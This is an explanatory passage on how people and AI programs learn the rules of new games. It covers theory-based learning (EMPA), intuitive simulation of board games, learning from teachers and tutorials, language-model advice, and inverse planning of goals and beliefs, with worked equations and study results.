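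The first term measures whether the description correctly predicts that the game ends or continues. The third measures how well it predicts the motion of freely moving objects. The collision term is 1 − ε if the description explains every event that happened and predicts none that didn't. Otherwise it is ε, a small number that allows for error. If ε were 0.01, a single collision would favour, by 99 to 1, a description that got it right over one that got it wrong.

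EMPA can learn a lot from one collision because it assumes that the same contact always has the same effect. If a later collision breaks a rule, EMPA searches for the smallest condition that would explain the exception, such as the player now holding a key, instead of treating the effect as random.

This assumption also makes exploration simple. EMPA usually learns most by bringing together objects from two classes that it has never seen touch, so it makes plans, sometimes long ones, just to do this. When it picks up an item, it plans to test its own contacts with other objects again, because carrying the item might change what those contacts do. It also tries to remove all the objects of a class, in case that wins the game.

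To plan, EMPA runs its most probable description as a simulator and imagines what different sequences of actions would do. It can't wait for a win to tell it that a plan is any good, since a win may be dozens of steps away, so it gives each imagined state a value:

V = R(goal) + R(subgoal) + R(gradient)

If the goal is to collect all the diamonds, the second term favours having fewer diamonds left and the third favours being closer to the next one. EMPA drops imagined states that contain nothing new, which keeps the number of possibilities manageable. While acting, it compares each result with its prediction, and it plans again if it isn't where it predicted it would be or if something dangerous nearby has moved unexpectedly.

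### How EMPA would play Bait

In the game Bait, the player has to pick up a key and take it to a door. Holes block the way, and walking into one is fatal. Pushing a box into a hole fills the hole and uses up the box. On the screen, these things are all plain squares that differ only in colour.

EMPA first waits for 15 steps to see what moves by itself. It then tries to touch a square of each unfamiliar colour. The order varies, but suppose it walks into a hole first. The attempt ends, and EMPA learns that this colour destroys the player, so from then on it plans routes that avoid holes. Next it touches a box, which slides. Since boxes can move, EMPA can now test what happens when a box touches other objects. It pushes one into a hole, and both disappear.

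That opens a path to another unknown colour, the key, and EMPA picks it up. Carrying the key might have new effects, such as letting it walk through walls, so it has reason to touch familiar objects again. It may have already bumped into the door without effect, but this time touching the door wins the level. EMPA explains the difference by revising its rule for the door to require that the player hold a key. It can use this theory to plan a route through any later level with the same objects, even if the layout is completely different.

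In tests by Tsividis and colleagues, EMPA finished all five levels of Bait in fewer than 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. They also tested Double DQN, a deep-learning program that learns from experience how valuable each action is in each situation, without building a model of the game's rules. It won the first level as quickly as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to get through the first two levels and failed to win the other three within a million steps.

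### People and EMPA on 90 games

For the full comparison, Tsividis and colleagues used 27 basic games and their variants, 90 games in all, with four to six levels each. They recruited 300 people, who played six games each, so each game had 20 players. All objects were plain squares, and the researchers shuffled the colours from player to player so that players could not guess an object's role from its colour. They told the players only which keys they could use, how to move between levels and that they should try to figure out how each game worked.

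They measured learning efficiency, κ, by combining how much of a game a player finished with how quickly:

κ = (levels completed / levels in game) × (levels completed / steps to completion)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 5/5 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who wins only two levels in the same number of steps scores 2/5 × 2/1,000 = 0.0008, less than a sixth as much, because winning fewer levels lowers both fractions.

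EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. It did better than people in roughly two-thirds of the games and worse in roughly a third. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow, a later deep-learning program designed to learn from less experience, did no better on average.

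Within a factor of ten is a loose standard, because it allows a hundredfold difference between the best and worst acceptable results. The comparison with deep learning is also lopsided, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge. People generally finished these games within 1,000 actions, when the deep-learning programs were still choosing actions at random. The gap shows how much a learner can gain from the right background knowledge and a way to plan with it, but it doesn't show that people learn as EMPA does.

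The players' movements are better evidence on that point. Both people and EMPA took short, direct paths to objects they hadn't yet touched. Once they knew what an object did, they mostly left it alone unless it helped them win. They touched deadly objects only a few times, whereas Double DQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them. When the researchers replaced EMPA's targeted exploration with random actions, it failed to win many of the games.

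After winning a level, people tend to repeat what worked, whereas EMPA may keep searching for other ways to win because it does not include the assumption that a game almost always has exactly one. People's habit can't come from recognising pictured objects, such as a key, because the games had no pictures. It seems to come from knowledge of how people make games, and it saves players a good deal of time.

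### What EMPA gets for free

EMPA receives a list of objects with their classes and positions instead of an image, and it is told at the start which object it controls and which ones are walls. Tsividis and colleagues think it could learn to identify both, though this would take more computing. People had to work out from the screen which square they controlled.

A bigger advantage is that the games are written in the same language as EMPA's theories, so the theories it considers almost certainly include one close to a game's actual rules. EMPA doesn't have to consider that a switch might act at a distance or that the game might depend on a count it can't see. A person learning a new game has no guarantee that the real rules are among the ones they would consider. Tsividis and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit EMPA's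 assumptions less closely.

Counting steps also doesn't measure how much thinking went into each one. The games kept running while people thought but paused for EMPA, which could take up to 24 hours of computing to play a game. Unlike EMPA, people can also learn about a game from instructions or from watching someone else.

Jaiswal and Srivastava (2024), in *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors*, object that theory-based methods rely on definitions of how objects interact that are supplied in advance. Their own program sorts objects into five categories: the player's figure, still things, good moving things, bad moving things, and things that the player's figure fires. It finds its own figure by looking for something unique and permanent that moves when it presses a key, and it learns from rewards and deaths which moving things to avoid. After training on a version of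 *Space Invaders*, it got the maximum score even when the researchers changed the pictures, while a standard deep-learning program dropped from 51% to 30% of the maximum. However, it got only 42% after they partly randomised the enemies' positions, a change that people handle easily. The program needs less help than EMPA but still a good deal, since it begins with a ready-made list of objects and the researchers chose its five categories.

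### Looking for theories in the brain

If people build theories of this kind, their brain activity may show signs of them. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) looked for these signs with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Thirty-two people each learned six games in the scanner, playing nine levels per game for a minute each. The researchers encoded the theories that EMPA forms as lists of numbers and compared these with the scans.

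They found evidence that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, represents the current theory. Changes to the theory coincided with activity there and in the occipital cortex and fusiform gyrus, two areas further back that help people see and recognise things. During these changes, the representation of the theory also briefly became stronger, and information seemed to flow from the prefrontal areas to those at the back.

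Tomov and colleagues propose that a theory held at the front of the brain predicts what the player is about to see. If a box disappears into a hole when the player expected it to stop at the edge, visual areas detect the mismatch and prompt a revision of the theory. The brain scans are consistent with this, but they are correlational. Surprising events also attract attention, so it is hard to be sure that activity at those moments reflects only a revised theory.

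A later analysis of the same recordings, *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), makes the result harder to interpret. It compared the encoded theories with the internal activity of language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave each model a text description of what the player could see at each moment, recorded its internal activity before it produced any words, and tested how well this activity predicted the brain scans. In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best language models, and below 0.015 for the encoded theories and for two deep-learning programs. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation, although Botos and colleagues say this is normal for similar studies.

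This doesn't mean that people learn games as language models do. The researchers cleared each model's context between moments, and giving the model a shorter history or leaving out general hints about how such games work hardly changed the results. Botos and colleagues therefore think they measured how the models represent the scene in front of the player, not how the models learn or plan. The encoded theories also leave out EMPA's exploration and planning. Still, a brain area whose activity partly fits EMPA's theories may not contain anything like them, since a system with no built-in rule language can fit that activity much better.

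The behaviour of the same people gives EMPA mixed support. Botos and colleagues compared how many steps people and programs took to win a level for the first time. The spread of these step counts was closer to the human spread for seven of the eight language models they tested than for EMPA. This comparison leaves out levels that a player never won, though, and the smallest of these models won just 11% of its levels, compared with 64% for EMPA and 75% for people. After the first win, EMPA was closer to people than the language models were. People typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again and EMPA needed 34, while the language models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. In many cases a language model repeated its first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in its written reasoning.

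People do not always work out a game. In the scanner, they won 93% of levels in Zelda, where the player takes a key to a door while avoiding monsters, but only 49% in Plaque Attack, where the player defends teeth against hamburgers and hot dogs.

### Judging a game before playing it

Board games usually come with their rules, but a new player still has to work out what those rules lead to, including who is likely to win and whether the game will be fun. In *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people do this, using 121 variations on noughts and crosses. In one, a player needs four in a row on a 10 by 10 board, and diagonals don't count. In another, the first player to get five in a row loses.

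Their explanation is a model they call the Intuitive Gamer. It imagines a few games between two players who have sensible aims but don't look far ahead, and it bases its judgment on how those games turn out. Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, give an early version of the rule by which the imagined players value a move:

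V = 2^(1 − d) + 2^(n₁) + 2^(n₂)

Here *d* is the distance from the centre of the board, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number n₁ is the length of the longest row that the move gives the player, plus 1 if that row wins. Only rows that still have space to grow into a winning one count. The number n₂ is the length of the longest row that the move stops the opponent from making, minus 0.5 unless that row would have won.

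Suppose a player needs four in a row to win. Completing the four adds 2⁵ = 32 to a move's value, and blocking the opponent's four adds 2⁴ = 16. Making a row of three adds 2³ = 8, and blocking a three adds 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The imagined player chooses moves at random, with odds that rise steeply with value. Other things being equal, it would make its own three about ten times as often as it would block the opponent's, and it would almost never miss a win. This looks a lot like the play of a beginner who knows the goal and pays some attention to the opponent but doesn't think several moves ahead.

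The model estimates whether a game is fair by averaging the results of its imagined games, scoring a win for the first player as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the first player wins four of six games, draws one and loses one, the expected payoff is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5, so the game favours the first player.

Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to estimate, from the written rules alone, how likely a game was to end in a draw and, if it didn't, how likely the first player was to win. Participants thought about each game for at least a minute. The Intuitive Gamer model accounted for 81% of the variation between games in people's average judgments. That is about as much as any model could achieve, because the judgments of half the participants accounted for only 82% of the variation in those of the other half.

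Models that use more computation to choose moves did worse. A version that looks about five moves ahead accounted for 66%, and Monte Carlo tree search, which many strong game-playing programs use to explore possible continuations, accounted for 60%. A model whose players move at random accounted for 48%. Between five and seven imagined games best reproduced how much people disagreed with one another.

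The participants could use an on-screen board as a scratchpad, and Zhang and colleagues report that many of them spontaneously played out games against an imaginary opponent. Their moves were often far from the best available. This is more direct evidence of how people reach their judgments, because the researchers could see some of the imagined play.

Fun is more subjective, but the same imagined games also predicted it well. Another 246 people rated how much fun the games would be. Collins and colleagues used the model's simulations to measure how evenly matched the players were, how often a thinking player would beat one who moved at random, and how long the game would last. People preferred balanced games that reward thought and are neither very short nor very long. Together the three measures accounted for 57% of the variation in average ratings, when only about 60% of that variation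 was predictable at all.

People seem to think in the same shallow way when they start to play. In a further experiment, 302 people played one another at 40 of the games and at ordinary noughts and crosses, once each, straight after reading the rules. The Intuitive Gamer explained their moves better than the deeper model or random play in 37 of the 41 games. It explained moves less well in noughts and crosses, where most people aren't beginners, and in some games in which completing a row loses. Towards the end of a game, models that look further ahead did about as well, perhaps because fewer moves were left to consider.

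All of these games have the same basic move, placing a piece on an empty square, and every player knew what counted as winning. The model defines progress as building a longer row, which follows directly from the winning condition. In a game with hidden rules, the player would first have to discover that rows matter, and the model does not explain how.

It does, however, apply to judgments about other players. When 314 new participants watched recordings of these matches and marked where the next piece should go, the Intuitive Gamer again came closer to their answers than the deeper model did. Part of the reason is that when the deeper model calculates that every move loses against perfect play, it rates all of them as equally good, while people still expect a beginner to block the most obvious threat.

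## How people learn from tutorials and advice

EMPA had to discover nearly every rule by playing. People often have help, such as a tutorial, a manual or a friend who warns them which objects are dangerous. Help saves time partly because a good helper picks useful evidence. Knowing that the helper picked it also lets the learner draw conclusions that the same evidence wouldn't support if it had turned up by chance.

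### Why a helper's choice is informative

Suppose a locked door has equal numbers of red and blue switches beside it. Either only the red switches open the door or both colours do, and the player thinks the two rules are equally likely. The player then sees one red switch open the door.

If someone picked a working switch at random, it was certain to be red under the red-only rule and had a 50% chance of being red under the second rule. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the red-only rule is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3.

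Now suppose a helper who knows the rule chose which working switch to show. If both colours worked, a blue switch would have been the better choice, because the player could have worked out the rule from it at once. The helper chose a red one, which suggests that the blue ones don't work.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this idea into a model called *pedagogical sampling*. The helper picks the evidence that best leads the learner to the truth, and the learner allows for this. For an example *d* and a hypothesis *h*:

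P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The first equation describes a teacher who prefers examples that would make the learner believe the truth. The number α sets the strength of that preference. At zero, the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and at very high values always picks the best one. Shafto and his co-authors used α = 1 throughout. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows how the teacher chooses.

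Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes that the example came up by chance, work out what a teacher would show that learner, and then update the learner to expect such a teacher.

In the switch example, the first learner gives the both-colours rule a probability of 1/3 after seeing red and 1 after seeing blue. A teacher who knows that both colours work therefore shows red and blue in the ratio 1/3 to 1, so red appears a quarter of the time. A learner who expects this and sees red gives the red-only rule a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8. Further rounds work the same way.

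| Rounds of reasoning about the helper | Chance of being shown red if both colours work | Probability of the red-only rule after seeing red |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Two | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| Three | 1/8 | 8/9 |

With enough rounds, the learner becomes almost certain, even though only one red switch has opened a door. A more determined teacher speeds this up, and with α = 2 the probability reaches 10/11 in the first round.

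People probably don't go through many such rounds in their heads. Shafto and colleagues say their equations describe where the reasoning ends up, and that the mind may get there without any explicit "she thinks that I think". The model Ying and colleagues used for keys and doors has a similar form, with the position of a key serving as the example.

### How people choose and read examples

In the first of three experiments, Shafto and colleagues showed 18 students rectangles on a board and asked them to pick points that would help someone else work out where each rectangle was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. When the students picked two points, they strongly favoured the corners for points inside the rectangle (87%) and positions close to the edge for points outside it (97%), after allowing for area. The model predicts both preferences, whereas random choice would scatter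 the points.

Other students had to draw the rectangle after seeing two points. When both points were inside the rectangle and students believed a teacher had chosen them, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. Students who had picked the points themselves, without knowing where the rectangle was, did not. Two points from a teacher are enough for a confident guess, although being certain of the rectangle takes six well-placed points.

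The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two groups saw different points as well as believing different things about them. The second experiment separated these differences. Twenty-eight people looked at 27 cards, each with a line on it, and chose three to teach someone how long the lines usually were. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line, although a random draw would mostly produce medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three cards and rated whether lines of other lengths belonged to the set. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen and others saw random ones. Within each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the cards and others that they were random. Whichever cards they saw, people who thought a teacher had chosen them accepted a narrower range of lengths, presumably because they expected a teacher to show the extremes. This is good evidence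 that beliefs about where examples come from change what people learn from them.

In the third experiment, which was about cause and effect, people taught which of three things switched on which others by choosing two to turn on. Their choices correlated closely with the model's (0.94 to 0.97). Learners matched the model less reliably. Those who had taught first showed all four effects the model predicted, while those who had only learned showed two. The researchers suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they used, so they don't have to work out again what a teacher would do.

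*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) found that some people chose what to teach as if they were tracking what the learner believed, while others followed simpler rules of thumb. Most language models made choices that fitted an ideal teacher who reasons about the learner's beliefs, but that doesn't establish that they reason this way. When the researchers added a step meant to support the models' teaching, the models could complete it sensibly but chose no better afterwards.

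More complicated lessons depend on how the examples relate to each other. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught text patterns by giving strings that did or didn't match. Their examples came in clusters. A learner could use this clustering, but a standard learning algorithm that treats each example as an independent draw would ignore it.

Being taught may also change what a learner expects the lesson to be about. Shafto and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy in one container and then, in full view, hid it in another. Ten-month-old babies often keep searching in the first container, but they did so much less when the adult did not call their names or catch their eye. The experimenters think the babies had taken the earlier hiding as a lesson that the first container is for toys. In Bayesian terms, being taught affects the prior here, because the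 baby expects to learn a general fact about the container, whereas pedagogical sampling affects the likelihood.

### What a lesson leaves out

If a helper shows a player only the red switch, the player may conclude that the blue ones don't work. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) tested whether young children also draw conclusions from what they aren't shown, and whether this stops them from exploring.

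Researchers built a toy out of coloured pipes with four hidden functions. Pulling out a yellow tube made a squeak, a concealed button turned on a light, a small pad played notes, and a black tube contained a mirror that reversed the viewer's face. Eighty-five children aged 4 and 5 played with it, one at a time, in a science museum. The experimenter told 25 of them "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made it squeak twice. For 20 others she did the same but broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. Another 20 saw her set off the squeak as if by accident, and the last 20 saw no demonstration. She told every child to see if they could figure out how the toy worked.

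| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The most informative comparison is between children whose lesson was interrupted and children whose lesson ended normally. Both groups saw the same demonstration and heard the same confident introduction, but in the interrupted lesson the experimenter might have been about to show something else. The children in that group found nearly twice as many of the other functions. The children who had a complete lesson played for less time, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because they also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute.

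A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether the lesson had to be addressed to the child. Children found an average of 0.50 of the other functions after a lesson of their own and 0.75 after overhearing one given to another child. They found 1.31 after overhearing the experimenter teach their parent, and 1.00 after watching her make the toy squeak for her own enjoyment. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that a teacher chooses examples to suit what the learner already knows. A lesson for another child is therefore also informative for a child who overhears it, while a lesson for an adult may leave out things that adults know. The researchers can't rule out that children paid less attention to their own parent than to an unfamiliar child, though those two groups learned about the squeaker equally well.

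The children's inference was reasonable but wrong, because the experimenter had deliberately held back three functions. The player at the door can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the helper knows only one switch, found by chance, and a 50% chance that the helper knows the rule and chooses as in the second round of the calculation. If both colours work, the chance that the helper shows red is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/6 = 1/3, so after the helper shows red, the probability of the red-only rule is 3/4. A player who assumes the helper knows the rule will put it at 6/7 and have less reason to try a blue switch.

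A game's designers know its rules, but they may leave things out of the tutorial because they like players to discover some for themselves. A player who assumes the designers only want to teach may conclude from a thorough tutorial that the game has no secrets, and so miss some.

A teacher who showed the children all four of the toy's functions would have taught them more than they learned by exploring, and would have left them little to discover. Bonawitz and colleagues don't conclude that teaching is bad, but they suggest that when a teacher knows only part of the material, letting learners investigate before the lesson may help.

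### When game tutorials help

Commercial games have to teach players who are free to quit. *The Impact of Tutorials on Games of Varying Complexity* (Andersen, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2012) reports a field experiment with more than 45,000 new players of three games that the researchers' group had made. In *Refraction*, players bend and split laser beams to power spaceships. In *Hello Worlds*, they run and jump as a character who exists in several worlds at once. In *Foldit*, they fold protein models with unusual tools, such as rubber bands that hold parts of the protein together.

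Each new player got one of eight versions of a game, chosen at random. The versions differed in whether they had a tutorial and whether they had a help button. The tutorial was either a series of short messages shown when players needed them or a manual shown before play, and some versions made players carry out its instructions before going on. The table gives medians for versions without a help button or forced steps.

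| Game | No tutorial | Messages when needed | Manual before play |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Foldit* | 510 seconds, 4 levels | 660 seconds, 7 levels | 570 seconds, 5 levels |
| *Refraction* | 1,050 seconds, 16 levels | 990 seconds, 15 levels | 1,020 seconds, 15 levels |
| *Hello Worlds* | 720 seconds, 10 levels | 750 seconds, 10 levels | 690 seconds, 10 levels |

Tutorials clearly helped in *Foldit*, especially when the advice came as players needed it. In the other two games, they made no reliable difference to playing time or levels completed, probably because people can work those games out from experience with similar ones and a little experimenting. New *Foldit* players, by contrast, don't know what tools such as rubber bands do to a protein. Andersen and colleagues also suggest that *Foldit* players may be more patient and more willing to read, since they have to download the game first.

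Forcing players to carry out each instruction didn't raise the median number of levels completed in any of the games. A help button on its own appeared to help a little in *Foldit*. In *Refraction*, players who had the button completed 14 levels instead of 16, even though only 31% of them ever pressed it, and the researchers could only guess why. Some of these smaller results may be due to chance, because the researchers ran 54 statistical tests and two or three would be expected to look significant even if the tutorials had no effect. The large gain in levels from the *Foldit* messages is much too strong to explain that way.

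The study measured how long people kept playing and how far they got, which is only indirect evidence of learning. It also can't show whether players who read a tutorial then explored less, as the children did.

Players worry about getting too much help. In *Support Autonomy*, Choong, Cmentowski and colleagues (2025) had 20 people play a new strategy game twice, once with an AI system that suggested a move every turn and once without it. In interviews, players said they wanted to decide when to get suggestions and didn't want advice to take away their reason to learn. This worry has some support in research the paper cites, in which an AI system's recommendations improved people's decisions but didn't by themselves help them learn.

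### Combining advice with play

Real advice is usually in words, and the learner has to combine it with what happens in the game. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a program that does both and compared it with people on ten games. Like EMPA, it represents each theory of a game as a short program in the Video Game Description Language. It judges a theory *T* by its experience *E* and by the advice *L* together:

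P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior, P(T), favours theories with fewer rules. It assigns a 25% chance that any two kinds of object affect each other, and a 10% chance that destroying a given kind of object counts towards winning or losing.

The program estimates P(E | T) by using the theory as a simulator. It sets the simulated game to the state before an action, repeats the action 20 times and counts how often the observed result occurs.

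The new part is P(L | T), the probability that someone who believed the theory would have given this advice. The researchers estimate it with a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B. They give the model a description of the theory, ask for advice to a future player and calculate how probable the model finds the exact message that the learner received. Any particular sentence is very improbable, but only the comparison between theories matters. If "avoid yellow at all cost!" is 20 times as probable from an adviser who believes that yellow kills as from one who doesn't, and the theories were equally plausible before, the first now has a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. (The 20 is only for illustration.)

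This method should also let the program learn from what an adviser leaves out. An adviser who knew that green killed as well would probably have said so, which makes a message about yellow alone less likely under a theory in which both colours kill. However, the program does not go through rounds of reasoning about what the adviser expects the learner to conclude.

There are more than 10²⁰ possible theories for a game with only five objects, so the program keeps 20 candidates and revises them one rule at a time. The language model also answers multiple-choice questions about what the advice implies, such as what yellow does to the player, and its answers make the program more likely to try some revisions. To decide what to do, the program looks for contacts between objects that would help it win or for which its 20 candidates predict different outcomes. It then uses its best theory to plan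 ten steps ahead.

The researchers analysed the play of 120 people, who each tried five games that showed only coloured squares. A third received no advice, a third received a message from an earlier player and a third received a message written by the program.

Without advice, the median player solved nine of the ten games and the program solved all ten. Advice from people reduced the median number of lives needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. Advice helped most when a game had several dangers or obscure rules and least when success depended on dexterity. In four of the games, players and programs that had been warned of a danger died 37% to 67% less often. In a game where objects combine to make new ones, those who knew this found the necessary combinations 43% to 83% faster.

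The same LLaMA model playing by itself, with a scratch pad for notes, never solved more than one level of a game, and in seven of the ten games it usually solved none. Reading advice did not significantly change its results. The model dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The program's advice helped people about as much as advice from other people did. The program learned more from program-written messages than from human-written ones, even when the program-written messages were based on a human player's game. Colas and colleagues attribute this to style. People wrote things like "orange is like terminator", which another person can use but the program has trouble interpreting. The program also has an advantage with its own messages because it uses the same language model to write messages and to estimate how likely a message is.

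About 11% of the human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and a program received a false warning about green blocks, which were harmless. Both avoided the blocks completely for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average. In principle, a single safe contact would have been strong evidence against the warning, but a learner who believes the warning avoids the blocks and so doesn't get that evidence.

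Incomplete advice caused a similar problem when the researchers passed messages down a chain of ten programs, each with only two lives. Results improved over the generations in all eight games that the first program hadn't already mastered. But in a game with two good strategies, later programs sometimes did worse than earlier ones, because a message could describe only one strategy and steered the next program away from the other.

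The games are written in the same language as the program's theories, which is also EMPA's main advantage. The program cannot judge whether an adviser is reliable, whereas people can do so by checking the advice against what they already believe.

### Giving AI systems the rules

As early as 2011, Branavan and colleagues built an agent that read a strategy game's manual to help it play. Current language models can read such text easily, so researchers can give them a game's rules to measure how much of its difficulty lies in discovering the rules.

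A short description of the rules can remove nearly all of a game's difficulty. In *DiG-bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of 70 text games when it had to discover the rules and 69 when it was given such a description. The description explained how the game worked and how to win but included no strategy. With it, the model also almost stopped using the sandbox that many of the games provide for experiments. This resembles the children who stopped exploring after a lesson, except that the model had the full rules and so had little left to find out.

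The benefit of being told the rules depends on the model. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover which paths are valid. Two models received a card with the true rules and, for comparison, a text of the same length with only general advice. The score measures action efficiency over the first five levels of eight games.

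| Model | No extra text | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

When given the rules, Opus 5 solved every level in all 40 runs. Its score of 97.8 somewhat overstates how well it compares with people, because the people who set the standard had to discover the rules and their failed attempts counted. The much smaller Qwen model hardly improved, so its main difficulty must have been something other than discovering the rules, such as planning a path that obeys them. Both models played with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made planning harder.

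Players can know a rule without knowing when to use it. In the card game studied in *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), one of the strongest moves is to stack an Attack card on an earlier one. Programs trained by playing one another stacked 31.9% of their Attacks. Two language models had the stacking rule word for word in their instructions, but Gemma-4-31B stacked 3.7% of its Attacks and Qwen3-30B 0.6%, which is less often than a player choosing moves at random.

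## How people infer what others want and believe

A game's tutorial can explain its rules but rarely explains what each character wants, so players have to infer that from what the characters do. Inverse planning is the most fully developed account of how they do this. In this account, the observer works out which goals and beliefs would have made the characters' actions sensible.

### Working backwards from an action

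Suppose a person leaves an office to buy lunch and can see two food trucks. A meal from the truck they prefer is worth 10 points to them, and a meal from the other is worth 5. The time and effort of walking subtract 2 points for the near truck and 6 for the far one. An observer knows all this except which truck the person prefers, and at first thinks each truck is equally likely to be the preferred one.

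The observer begins by working out the utility of each walk under each preference, which is the value of the meal minus the cost of getting it. People don't always choose the option with the highest utility, so the next step is to turn the utilities into probabilities. Most models use the softmax formula:

P(a | g) = exp(β × U(a, g)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′, g))

Here *a* is the action, *g* is the goal or preference being considered, and U(a, g) is the utility of *a* to someone with goal *g*. The function exp(x) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum covers every available action a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option. When β is 1, as in this example, they are about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as one worth one point less.

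| If the person prefers | Utility of near truck | Utility of far truck | Chance of going near | Chance of going far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The near truck | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| The far truck | 5 − 2 = 3 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Bayes' rule then converts these into the probability of each preference given the person's choice. If the person walks to the far truck, the probability that they prefer it is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.0001), or more than 99.9%. If they walk to the near truck, the probability that they prefer that one is 0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.27), or about 0.79. The longer walk is stronger evidence because someone who prefers the near truck has no reason to take it, while someone who prefers the far truck will quite often settle for the near one, since the walk uses up most of the advantage. If the far truck were further away, so that walking there subtracted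 8 from its value, choosing the near truck would raise the probability that the person prefers it to only 0.58.

The difference also depends on β. If the observer thought the person chose very carefully, with β at 5, even the short walk would make the observer about 99% sure that the person preferred the near truck, since a careful person who preferred the far truck would have gone there.

The observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a path, so weak evidence from each step accumulates. If each of five steps is twice as likely under one goal as under another, the whole path favours the first goal by 32 to 1.

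### Goals in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's judgments follow this kind of calculation. Sixteen people watched a dot move around a grid of 17 by 9 squares. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, and in some scenes it had a gap. After each of 99 partial paths, the animation paused and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

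In scenes where the gap offered a shortcut to B, people doubted that an alien going around the wall was heading for B. When the wall had no gap, they judged A and B about equally likely from the same movements. People therefore considered what the alien could have done instead. When an alien went around the wall and then turned towards B, people quickly changed their answer to B.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw each path to its end and judged which place had been the alien's goal at some earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw an alien reach the same goal one to four times and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between people's judgments and those of four models, which make different assumptions about the alien's goal.

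| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the path | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| It can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It can include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It is whatever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last row shows a simple shortcut that ignores everything before the latest step. In the first two experiments, it does nearly as well as the best planning model, since the two make similar predictions for most of the paths. They differ more clearly when an alien had gone around the wall instead of through the gap and its latest step fitted A and B equally well. In those scenes, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the shortcut's ratings were almost equal.

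Different planning models matched people's judgments best in different experiments. This is a slight weakness, because a researcher who can choose the kind of goal afterwards can fit the data more easily. Baker and colleagues suggest that people make this choice themselves. They calculated how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using people's judgments. In every experiment, the model that explained the movements best also matched people's judgments best.

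### Beliefs about what is out of sight

The aliens could see the whole maze, so observers didn't have to think about what an alien believed. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added a building that blocked the view. A student leaves an office to look for lunch on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks. Each space may hold a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican truck. The student sees the Korean truck in the near space but walks past it and around the building. The student then finds the Lebanese truck in the far space and goes back to the Korean one.

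People who watched this judged that the student liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so viewers explained the student's walk by inferring both a desire for food that wasn't there and a false belief about where to find it.

To make the same inference, the model has to consider beliefs and desires together:

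P(b₀, b₁, d, v, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) × P(b₁ | v, b₀) × P(v | s) × P(b₀, d, s)

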